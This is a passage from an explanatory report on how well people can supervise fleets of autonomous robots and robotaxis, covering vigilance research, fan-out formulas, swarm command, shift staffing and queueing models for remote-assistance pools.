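So the complacent participants could see the failures but had stopped looking often enough, because the other tasks needed their attention and the gauges seemed not to. A robot supervisor who writes incident reports or answers customers during quiet periods is in the same position. Such work may relieve boredom, but it draws attention away from the camera feed as long as the robot behaves consistently. Extra tasks that involve the robot being watched, such as confirming its next turn, should carry less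 of this risk.

The experiment doesn't settle how people behave with very reliable machines, because its automation missed malfunctions many times in an afternoon and the sessions were short enough for participants to remember that the automation could fail.

### Out of the loop

Noticing a failure helps little if the watcher doesn't understand what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with computer help that ranged from none, through advice they could accept or reject, to full automation. The computer then failed, and they had to decide by themselves.

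People who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the trip. Intermediate levels of automation, in which the person still took part in the decision, did less harm. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people passively receiving information instead of actively processing it. The out-of-the-loop effect is therefore a loss of understanding, and it can occur even in someone who watches the screen throughout. For example, a supervisor who has watched a robot for three hours may know that it is on the north side of the street but not why it crossed over.

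Skill fades over a longer period than Endsley and Kiris's experiment could cover. Lisanne Bainbridge had already described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial plants and aircraft but also applies closely to robot fleets.

Her argument starts with designers who regard people as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and two new duties, checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't. People are bad at checking for rare faults, as Mackworth had shown. If the automation decides faster than a person can, or uses more information than a person can consider, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Taking over requires manual skill and a feel for how the system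 behaves, and the operator has lost both through lack of use. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge's objection to having an alarm do the checking was that someone would have to notice when the alarm failed. She also concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, even though it rarely needs a person. At one failure in 125 shifts, a supervisor cannot learn on the job how to handle failures, so regular practice in a simulator has to supply nearly all of the experience.

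Bainbridge's argument is weaker for robots that can stop safely and wait, because the supervisor has time to work out what is happening and needs no steering skill. The problem is most serious when a person must notice a failure unprompted and correct it by hand within seconds, which is roughly the job of a safety driver.

### People watching cars and robots

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and takes over if the automation makes a mistake. In 2018 Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton reported an experiment in which people in a simulator watched for hazards during a 40-minute automated drive. The participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, much like people in laboratory vigilance tasks. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how people in this state then tend to become drowsy and distracted, and are likely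 to turn to activities unrelated to driving. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe was looking at her phone.

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to remote supervision. In the tunnel experiment described earlier, people overlooked a robot that was moving smoothly in the wrong direction, although they were fresh and expected trouble. This was not a vigilance decrement, so breaks would not have prevented it. *Attune* tracked people's eyes as they watched two robots through six video streams, then asked them to explain why their gaze had moved. Gaze patterns varied between people and between scenarios. The paper also cites older work showing that people look more at places where they expect something to happen, which suggests that the most dependable robot on a screen may get the fewest glances.

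Neither study followed paid staff through a full shift. The companies that answered Senator Markey could presumably measure how their own staff's attention changes over a shift, but their letters describe rules for keeping people alert and give no detection rates.

### What keeps a watcher alert

Breaks are the best-supported way to keep people attentive. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rests, Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which participants had a 30-second break every five minutes. Their detection and reaction times deteriorated much less than those of people who watched continuously. Short breaks are easy to provide if someone or something else can watch the robot in the meantime.

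Having two people alternate half-hours at the screen would keep each watch no longer than the period in which most of the decline in vigilance occurs, but it doubles the staff needed for every screen. Each change also brings in someone who doesn't yet know the scene. An overlap of a minute or so would help, as would avoiding changes while the robot is crossing a road.

Inserting staged failures makes the events a person watches for less rare. Airports already do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the later test. For the robot above, one staged failure an hour would give the watcher 1,000 tests for every real failure. These tests would also measure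 the share of failures the person catches. Measuring that share from 100 real failures instead would take one watcher 12,500 shifts, or about 57 years.

Staged failures cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and watchers may learn to tell them from real ones. The system must also keep a watcher's response to a test from stopping a real robot, and something else has to monitor the robot while the test is on the screen.

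Gaze monitoring uses a camera to detect when a person looks away or closes their eyes. It should catch sleep and phone use, but it can't detect the mind-wandering that underload theories use to explain lapses in attention, because a person can daydream with their eyes on the screen. *Attune* also notes that eye tracking alone cannot determine why someone's gaze moved. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that drivers of partly automated cars quickly adapted to attention reminders and responded faster to them, but it warned that this did not necessarily make them more attentive to the road.

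Alerts go further, since they take over part of the watching. Over a long watch, people detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and a signal that is both seen and heard works better than either alone. Longer signals are easier to catch, up to about four seconds, and so are signals that always appear in the same place. But each alert that works gives the supervisor another reason not to look for the failures it doesn't cover. If an operating company's alerts cover nine-tenths of failures and it relies on the supervisor to catch the rest, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's result suggests that it should test whether the supervisor does.

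Bonuses appear to do little. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improved performance only in brief bursts.

### Twelve-hour and eight-hour shifts

Four of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how long their remote staff work.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and further breaks, lengths not given |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of seated work, plus breaks | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
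| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Waymo | 9 hours in the examples given | Staff can log out when they need to |

The gap between Aurora and Tesla is smaller over a week than over a day. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's staff alternate between four shifts one week and three the next, which averages 42 hours a week including breaks. Tesla allows at most five days in a row. Five of its shifts come to 42.5 hours if the breaks are added to the seated time, as Tesla's letter seems to mean. Aurora asks for about the same amount of work in fewer, longer days. Its staff get more days off to recover, but the last hours of a 12-hour night shift come when sleepiness is likely to be worst. Aurora trains its staff to manage fatigue and lets them take time off for fatigue without penalty.

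These people mainly answer requests from vehicles that need help, so they don't have to watch a vehicle continuously. If they did, every one of the schedules would be far too long. Even May Mobility's 75 minutes between breaks is more than twice the time the vigilance decrement normally takes to develop fully. The greater danger for people answering requests is that fatigue makes them slower or less careful in judging a request late in the shift. How serious that is depends partly on how many requests each person handles, which none of the companies has published.

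The companies also try to limit distraction. Aurora restricts conversation and the use of personal devices in the workspace, Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and May Mobility blocks general web browsing at its workstations. Tesla says its software can detect inattentiveness and respond to it, but doesn't explain how or say how often the software is right. Limits on distraction make sense for people who get a steady flow of requests. On a quiet night, though, they may leave someone alone for hours with a screen on which nothing happens, in conditions much like those Mackworth created for his experiments.

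## Calculating how many robots one person can supervise

Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars work out to about 43 cars each. Whether a person can keep up with that many depends mainly on how often each car needs help and how long the help takes. Researchers have devised several formulas to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively at once. These formulas are good at identifying impossible staffing plans but much worse at predicting how many robots a real person can handle.

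### The basic formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a supervisor spends on the robot each time it needs attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich plotted how a robot's effectiveness falls as the time since anyone last attended to it grows. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below a minimum that the designer chooses. An operating company that accepts a delivery robot standing still for five minutes therefore gets a longer neglect time from the same robot than one that doesn't.

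Suppose that each robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. Its full cycle lasts 11 minutes, and the supervisor works for 1 of them. The share of the supervisor's time that one robot takes up is

IT / (NT + IT) = 1/11, or about 9%.

Dividing the whole of the supervisor's time by this share gives the fan-out:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 10/1 + 1 = 11 robots.

The "+ 1" is the robot that the supervisor is helping while the other ten run. The result is exact only if each robot stops just as the supervisor finishes with the one before, and the supervisor works every second of the shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, one person could supervise only 7 of these robots (0.7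 × 11 = 7.7).

The formula can also give an upper limit on a company's request rate when the company keeps that rate secret. If all of Waymo's cars are running and its assistants keep up, each car can take up at most 60/43, or about 1.4, minutes of an assistant's time per hour. At 45 seconds a request, that is at most about two requests an hour, though the true figure could be far lower.

A higher fan-out isn't always a gain. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Halving the speed in the example would raise neglect time to 20 minutes and fan-out to 21. But 20 robots at half speed cover the same ground as 10 at full speed, and the operating company would have to buy ten more robots.

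### Activity time and the maze races

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the time people actually left robots alone. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots well before the robots reached a dead end. Users also gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. And a robot often kept moving while its user was attending to it, so some of its running time wasn't neglect time.

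Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is

FO = AT / IT, where AT = O × IT + NT,

and O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. A car moves almost all the time that someone is steering it, so O is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, and the formula gives the sensible answer that a person can drive one car. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but it may then run for months.

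When O is 1, this formula gives the same result as the basic one. When O is 0, it gives 10 robots instead of 11 in the example above, because it counts only the robots that are working, not the one standing still for help. The more important difference is that measured activity time reflects the user's habit of stepping in early, which a test of the robot alone leaves out.

To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had people guide simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Their early volunteers were paid for their time, and some made little effort, so the researchers held races for groups of eight with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers took the average number of active robots as the fan-out. They used three kinds of robot with identical controls. The last column below comes from a race on a lower-resolution display, where people had to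 scroll to see the whole maze.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round the obstacles within its sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly because most of it is thinking, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. If the controls determine interaction time, it should be the same for all three robots. In the two races without scrolling, it did not differ significantly between robots, even though the best robot's fan-out in the first race was 3.5 times the worst's. This supports the formula only indirectly, because they used the formula itself to calculate the interaction times.

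The results also show that it makes little sense to quote a fan-out for a robot by itself. Reducing the number of obstacles raised the planning robot's fan-out by 78%, and a worse screen lowered it by 22%. A delivery company that measures fan-out on wide suburban pavements can't assume the same figure for a crowded city centre.

In another race, the researchers changed the robots' speed. As the bouncing robot got faster, its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the calculated effort per interaction fell by nearly 30%. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that an interaction includes deciding which robot needs attention and remembering what it was doing, as well as solving its problem and giving the command. Deciding and remembering take longer when there are more robots, so a company that times its staff with one robot each will overestimate how many they can manage.

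### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic formula leaves no room for a robot that needs help and isn't getting it. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 10 minutes of neglect time, 1 minute of interaction and 1 minute of waiting per cycle, the fan-out is 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6, compared with 11 if there were no waiting.

A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot, hasn't noticed that it needs help, or has turned to it but is still working out where it is and what it was trying to do. Cummings and Mitchell count this last delay as part of interaction time (IT), so it should not also be counted in wait time (WT). They have no separate figure for it because their software could not detect when a person had finished reorienting.

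Their experiment suggests that failing to notice costs the most. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. They worked through two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The computer's help varied between participants:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
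- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the person had 30 seconds to veto.

Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the participant had not noticed they needed attention, 82 seconds while the participant dealt with them, and 35 seconds in a queue. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put their measurements from the harder session into the formulas, waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36% even with automatic arming and firing, and by up to 67% with other kinds of help.

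The computer's suggestions for avoiding busy periods did the most harm, because participants spent their spare moments adjusting the schedule to follow them and lost track of the drones. A company that operates robots could easily repeat this mistake by giving supervisors a dashboard that encourages constant small adjustments.

Only three people received each kind of help, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Everyone also had four drones, so nobody tested the calculated capacities by adding or removing one.

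Cummings and Mitchell's formula counts all the time robots spend waiting against the supervisor's capacity, which makes sense if the aim is to keep robots from waiting. But when a robot waits in a queue, the supervisor is using that minute to help another robot. Each robot in the example then has a 12-minute cycle and still takes up only 1 minute of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor could in principle keep 12 robots going, though each would be idle for longer. If a robot waits because nobody noticed it, the supervisor may not be helping another robot, and the minute may be lost.

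For a company that can tolerate waiting, 11 may be a lower limit on how many robots one person can supervise rather than an upper limit. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found in simulations that the largest team one person could manage was never smaller than the basic fan-out, and could be larger when task lengths varied or the robots differed. She also found that more got done when the person first helped the robots that could return to work soonest, rather than taking them in order of arrival. Which limit applies depends on how much harm waiting does. A warehouse robot that stands idle for three minutes loses a little output, but a robotaxi that stands across a junction for that long causes much more trouble.

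### Two, four, six and eight robots

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people direct teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8 simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

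People collected more objects as the team grew from two robots to six, but no more with eight. The larger teams collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched them from deeper in the maze. People also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, partly because they misjudged how long it would take to get all the robots out. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

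Crandall and Cummings then asked whether observations of only one team size could have predicted this result. The basic formula failed because its answer rose almost in step with the number of robots people had been given. With two robots, participants had time to change routes and goals whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly, and each change shortened the neglect time. With eight, they mostly let a robot carry on until it arrived. Interaction time changed by only about two seconds. A pilot project with two robots per person can therefore make the robots seem to need much more attention than they would in a larger fleet.

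Including waiting time made the predictions fairly consistent, but too low. A method that also accounted for the robots' performance predicted three robots from all but one of the team sizes, and five from the remaining one. None of the four methods tested reliably predicted the right range.

The researchers had more success with a computer simulation that used the full distribution of measured times and how people chose which robot to help next. Its predictions for objects collected and robots lost were close to the real results, though slightly pessimistic, and became less accurate the further the predicted team size was from the observed one. This is a good reason for an operating company to run trials near the team size it intends to use and to add robots in small steps. The company should count the robots that get into trouble as well as the work they finish, because in this experiment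 losses rose before output levelled off.

### What the supervisor believes the robot can do

The fussing in the two-robot sessions points to a flaw in the idea of neglect time. How long a person leaves a robot alone depends partly on the robot and partly on the person's opinion of it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can operate by itself from how long its supervisor estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the number of robots a person actually manages falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate widens. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed, and their new model came closer.

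A supervisor who misjudges how long a robot can run unattended will take on too few robots or too many. If each robot can run for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, a supervisor with a correct estimate can handle 11 robots and keep 10 running. A supervisor who thinks the robots can run for only 4 minutes has time for 5, with 4 running at any moment. One who thinks they can run for 15 minutes takes on 16, but each stands idle for 5 minutes before the supervisor returns. On average, only 10 of the 16 are running, so the five extra robots add no work.

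Perkins and colleagues found that the common models overestimate how many robots one person can supervise, while Crandall and Cummings found that including waiting time gave too low a figure. The results probably differ because neglect time was measured differently. It comes out too long when it is based only on the robot's ability, since that leaves out the supervisor's doubts, and too short when it is measured from people with too little to do.

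Training therefore has a value that the basic formula leaves out, because a company could raise fan-out without changing its robots by teaching supervisors which situations the robots handle well. Training that overemphasizes the robots' strengths would produce the complacency described in the last section, so supervisors also need to see the robots fail.

### Ten robot arms and simultaneous calls

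A recent estimate from robot learning shows that an average can mislead. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to do difficult tasks, such as fitting a disc over a rod, partly by having it practise the easier reverse. Taking the disc off also reset the scene for the next attempt. When the arm failed to reset the scene, a person stepped in. Over runs of 17 to 41 minutes on four tasks, this took between 21 and 45 seconds in total.

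Qiao and colleagues multiplied these times by ten to estimate the load on one person supervising ten arms. That person would be busy 8.5% of the time if the arms were doing the disc task and 30.8% of the time if they were doing the test tube task, the most demanding one. With the same measurements, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 118 arms for the disc task and 33 for the test tube task.

Nobody has run ten arms this way, and Qiao and colleagues point out that their averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or on waiting times. Suppose that each of ten arms needs help for 3.08% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the other nine needs help at the same moment as a given arm is

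1 − (1 − 0.0308)⁹ ≈ 0.25.

Even though the supervisor is free for more than two-thirds of the shift, about one arm in four would request help while another also needed it. The supervisor would also have to notice which arm had stopped and get to it, and a test with a single arm can hardly measure how long that takes.

Real calls for help are often not independent. If a power failure or a badly made batch of test tubes stops all ten arms together and each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits three minutes, even though the supervisor's average workload for the day hardly changes. Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the arms' schedules and pausing only the arm that is waiting, but they have not tested this. Pausing is harmless for a robot arm on a bench, but three minutes is a long time for a pavement robot to wait at a road crossing, as the last of ten would if a sudden downpour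 stopped them all.

### Unequal robots and linked tasks

All of these formulas use one neglect time and one interaction time for the whole team. If the robots differ, averaging their times gives the wrong answer. The safer method is to add up the share of the supervisor's time that each robot takes:

total load = the sum of IT / (NT + IT) over all the robots.

For example, a person might supervise five robots that each run for 10 minutes and then need 1 minute of help, plus an older one that runs for 2 minutes and then needs 2. The five take up 45% of the supervisor's time and the old one takes up 50%, so the supervisor is almost fully occupied. Averaging the times across all six robots first gives a neglect time of 8.7 minutes and an interaction time of 1.2, and the formula then gives a fan-out of 8. But eight robots in the same mixture would need 127% of one person's time. Retiring the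 old robot, or giving it to someone else, would free more time than any improvement to the other five.

Linked tasks cause a different error. Crandall and Cummings assumed that each robot works independently of the others, but a robot stuck in a warehouse aisle can block four more behind it. The supervisor may receive one call or five, and the warehouse loses five robots' work until someone clears the first. The formula then greatly underestimates the work lost to waiting. The supervisor also needs to know which robot is causing the blockage, since helping the others first achieves nothing.

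Sometimes the task limits the number of useful robots before the supervisor's attention does. For example, five delivery orders an hour don't require twenty robots, however good the supervisor is. Olsen and Wood saw this limit, which they called task saturation, in their early trials. All the robots started in one corner of the maze and got in each other's way, so the measured fan-out was low although people could have handled more robots.

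### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

One person could supervise more than 100 vehicles, which is surprising given experiments in which people struggled with four drones or lost robots with six. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied this in the field exercises of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The swarms mixed ground rovers with multi-rotor drones and gathered information at military training sites built to resemble towns, where buildings interfere with communications. Over the four-year project, researchers deployed swarms of up to 250 vehicles.

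According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the person in charge, called the swarm commander, selected "plays" in a virtual-reality interface, much as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments where necessary. In the mission it describes, all the vehicles deployed at the start of the shift. The commander then issued one tactic after another but did not drive any of the vehicles, which navigated and carried out the tactics by themselves.

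Every ten minutes, commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they felt. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors that recorded their bodies' responses. An algorithm used the readings to estimate their overall workload and the load on separate senses.

Adams said that the commander's estimated workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time", and that the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult heat, cold or wind. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one particularly challenging experiment lasting several days, commanders were overloaded 3% of the time. According to a summary published with Mobility Engineering Technology's article, the longest overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, and 95% of the workload estimates were in the normal range. The summary does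 not make clear how much of the exercise these figures cover.

These are good results for a field test with real machines in bad weather. But they measure the commander's workload, and a low workload doesn't prove that the commander knew what all the vehicles were doing. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, drones waited longest when participants were inactive because they hadn't noticed a problem.

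"One person" also needs some qualification. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by a team in the same programme, lists five human roles behind its swarm: a commander, an operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission but didn't directly command the vehicles. A staffing estimate based on OFFSET should therefore cover everyone who kept the swarm going, including the people on the ground.

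### Why commanding a group is different

Ordering 20 drones to search a building takes a commander about as long as ordering 10, because either order is a single decision. Suppose that 100 robots each run for 10 minutes and then need 1 minute of individual attention. One person can supervise at most 11 of them, so the 100 robots need at least ten supervisors. If the robots are instead divided into five groups, and each group carries out a play for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention to start the next, the five groups take up 5/11, or about 45%, of one person's time.

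Commanding robots in groups saves time only on giving instructions. If each robot also needs a three-minute rescue once every ten hours, 100 robots need ten rescues an hour, which take up another 50% of the supervisor's time. Adding 100 more robots to the same five groups would leave the time spent on plays unchanged but double the rescues, and one person could no longer cope.

A swarm can avoid many of these rescues because its robots are interchangeable. If 3 of the 20 drones searching a building drop out, the others can cover their rooms, and the commander may not need to do anything until the mission is over. A robotaxi carrying a passenger or a delivery robot carrying someone's lunch isn't interchangeable, so it needs help when it gets stuck, even if the rest of the fleet is doing well.

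This makes the OFFSET result harder to apply to deliveries than one might expect from the headline number. Adams said that large-scale drone delivery would require one person to be responsible for very large numbers of drones, and described her group's work as a first step towards the data such a system would need. A company could use group commands, for example to ground all its drones when a storm approaches, but the drones that need individual attention would still limit how many one person can supervise.

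### Sharing robots between two supervisors

Adding a second supervisor when one person has too many robots doesn't necessarily double the amount of work done. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 32 working in pairs on a simulated bomb-disposal job. Half of the groups had six robots that searched buildings for bombs and needed close attention. The other half had six of these robots plus eight that swept for mines and could search an area largely by themselves. Members of a pair could each command any robot and talk through a chat window, and they had no assigned roles.

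When people used only the bomb-searching robots, those working alone kept an average of 3.5 active, compared with 2.2 per person in pairs. Pairs found about 7 bombs and individuals found 5. With both kinds of robot, pairs found about 30 mines in 20 minutes and individuals found 28, so a second person added little to the mine search. Whetten and colleagues explain that most mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and the rest were harder to find and less worth finding. There was also a limit to how many robots could usefully search five buildings.

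In the condition with both kinds of robot, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure. The second person mostly added spare capacity, which the task gave the pair little chance to use.

Pairs also tended to divide the work, with one person taking the mines and the other the bombs. Pairs that divided the mine-sweeping robots more unevenly found more mines (a correlation of 0.89), although this seems to rest on only eight pairs. There was no such pattern for bombs. Specialising probably helps because a person who stays with one kind of robot has less to remember at each switch, but the pairs that specialised may simply have been better organised.

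To measure the value of spare capacity, Whetten and colleagues simulated supervisors who could use free time to help robots before they needed it. Two supervisors with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% to account for communication. Much of this advantage comes from their assumption that a robot's performance starts to decline as soon as the supervisor turns away, so early attention always helps. A delivery robot that drives equally well until it gets stuck would gain nothing from an early visit. With such robots, a second supervisor's free time is useful because that person is available when two robots get stuck at once.

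## Staffing a fleet around the clock and through emergencies

An operating company that offers rides or deliveries at any hour has to keep its supervisors' desks occupied at any hour too. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 of them, one desk staffed day and night takes

168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time workers.

Watching each of Waymo's 3,000 cars one-to-one would therefore take 3,000 × 4.2 = 12,600 people. Keeping 70 shared desks occupied, one for each remote assistant on duty, takes 70 × 4.2 = 294 people.

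Both figures leave out holidays, illness and breaks. If a person works 220 shifts a year and, using May Mobility's figure, spends 6 hours 55 minutes of each one actively working, they cover about 1,520 of the year's 8,760 hours, so each desk needs nearly 5.8 people. The shared desks then need about 400 people, and one-to-one watching needs more than 17,000. However, cars don't need watching while they are parked and charging. If each car is out for 16 hours a day, the basic figure for one-to-one watching falls from 12,600 to 8,400.

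Waymo reported over 400,000 rides a week. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, one watcher per car would add about $38 to the cost of each ride if the cars are out around the clock, or $25 if they are out for 16 hours a day, while seventy shared desks add about 90 cents.

Shift patterns change these numbers a little. Aurora's 12-hour shifts average 42 hours a week, so exactly four people can cover a desk around the clock. May Mobility mostly avoids nights. The shifts in its letter to Markey start no earlier than 7:45 a.m. and end by 6 p.m., and covering those hours seven days a week takes only about 1.8 people per desk.

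Waymo has sites in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. In winter, 10 pm to 6 am in San Francisco is 2 pm to 10 pm in Manila, so the Philippine staff can cover much of the American night without working through their own. They can't do all the night work, because according to Waymo's letter to Markey, its entire event response team, which deals with collisions, police and towing, is in the United States. Having several sites also keeps help available to the fleet if one site loses power.

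### Forty-three cars per supervisor, or ten

Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, compares Waymo's 43 cars per remote assistant with figures for the Chinese robotaxi companies WeRide and Pony AI. The Chinese figures come from the newsletter *AV Market Strategist*, whose author listened to the companies' calls with investors.

| Company | Vehicles per supervisor | Where the figure comes from |
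|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Fleet divided by staff on duty, February 2026 |
| WeRide | 40 in 2025, 10 a year earlier | Company's statement to investors |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Same newsletter |
| Pony AI | 20 | Same newsletter |

The ratios in the table depend on what each company counts, so they are not a reliable ranking of the companies' software. A company can count its whole fleet or only the vehicles in service, and it can count the supervisors on duty or all those it employs. Suppose that 2,000 of Waymo's 3,000 cars are on the road on a given afternoon. There are then 29 cars in service for each supervisor on duty, compared with 43 if the whole fleet is counted. Dividing the whole fleet by the 294 people needed to fill the desks gives 10 cars per person.

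WeRide's reported improvement from 10 to 40 is hard to interpret because Elektroniktidningen does not explain what WeRide counted in either year. Switching from counting everyone employed to counting only those on duty would produce a gain of about the same size. There is no sign that WeRide changed its method, and its software may well need less help than before.

Staffing also depends on rules and local conditions. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the requirement. Under such a rule, a company needs the same number of operators for a given fleet, however good its cars are. A new service needs someone on duty from its first day, even if it has only three cars.

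Newer fleet figures exist, but without matching staff figures. WeRide's *Accelerating European Expansion Through Proven Asset-Light Model, Driving Rapid Overseas Revenue Growth* (2026) reports about 3,400 vehicles at the end of July, including just over 1,800 robotaxis. wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* puts Pony AI's fleet at 2,768 at the end of September. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reports that Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September but did not disclose its exact fleet size or the number of cars in service. Combining these fleet figures with last winter's staff figures would produce a ratio that no company has ever had. Waymo also told Markey that requests grow more slowly than the miles its cars drive, so it doesn't expect to add staff in proportion to cars.

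### A shared pool is a queue

In the fan-out formulas, each supervisor has a fixed set of robots. Waymo's remote assistants instead return to a general pool after finishing with a car and take the next request from any car.

The work that arrives at such a pool, called the offered load, is

offered load = requests per hour × hours needed per answer.

Suppose that 1,000 robots each request help once every two hours and each request takes one minute to answer. Supervisors would receive 500 requests an hour, enough work for 500 × 1/60 ≈ 8.3 people. Eight supervisors would fall steadily behind. Nine could keep up on average, but requests arrive irregularly, and nine people who are nearly always busy would have little spare time to catch up after a burst of requests.

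Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, worked out the effect in 1917 for telephone calls. For an offered load a and N supervisors (N must be larger than a), the chance that a request has to wait is

P = B / (S + B), where B = (a^N / N!) × N / (N − a) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)!

and the average wait is P × time per answer / (N − a). For the 1,000 robots, this gives:

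| Supervisors on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 56% | 3% | 0.2 seconds |

Going from 9 supervisors to 12 shortens the average wait from more than a minute to 3 seconds and keeps each supervisor's workload just below the 70% limit used earlier. Adding three more brings almost no further benefit on a normal day.

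These waits are so short because the supervisors share the robots. If the company gave each of ten supervisors 100 robots of their own, the average wait would be 5 minutes, compared with 18 seconds when the same ten people share all 1,000. With separate groups, one supervisor can have four robots waiting while another has none.

Larger pools of supervisors are also more efficient. Ten thousand of these robots would need about 95 supervisors, rather than 120, to keep waits at least as rare as they are with 12 supervisors for 1,000 robots. The ratio would rise from 83 robots per supervisor to 105 without any improvement in the robots. This is another reason not to compare a large company's ratio directly with a small one's.

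Waymo says most of its requests leave the queue before anyone answers, so Erlang's formula overestimates the wait. The formula can also underestimate it, because not everyone in the pool can take every request. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes tasks that range from checking that a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and staff need a separate certification for the harder ones. If only 20 of the 70 people on duty can do a task, the queue for that task has 20 supervisors. Outsiders can't put real request rates into the formula because the companies withheld them from Markey's office.

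The most dangerous assumption is that requests arrive independently of one another.

### When 300 robots need help at once

Suppose an incident in one part of the city causes 300 of the 1,000 robots to request help ten times an hour each. They generate 3,000 requests an hour and the other 700 generate 350, for a total of 3,350, enough work for 56 supervisors. The 12 supervisors on duty can clear at most 720 an hour, so at first the backlog grows by about 44 requests a minute.

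The queue eventually stops growing because a robot waiting for an answer doesn't send a second request. After ten minutes, roughly 200 robots are waiting. If the supervisors answer requests strictly in order, the queue levels off at about 410 stopped robots, each of which waits more than half an hour. About 155 of these are outside the affected district and have ordinary problems that would normally take a minute to solve. They are delayed because the whole fleet shares one pool of supervisors, an arrangement that works well on a quiet day.

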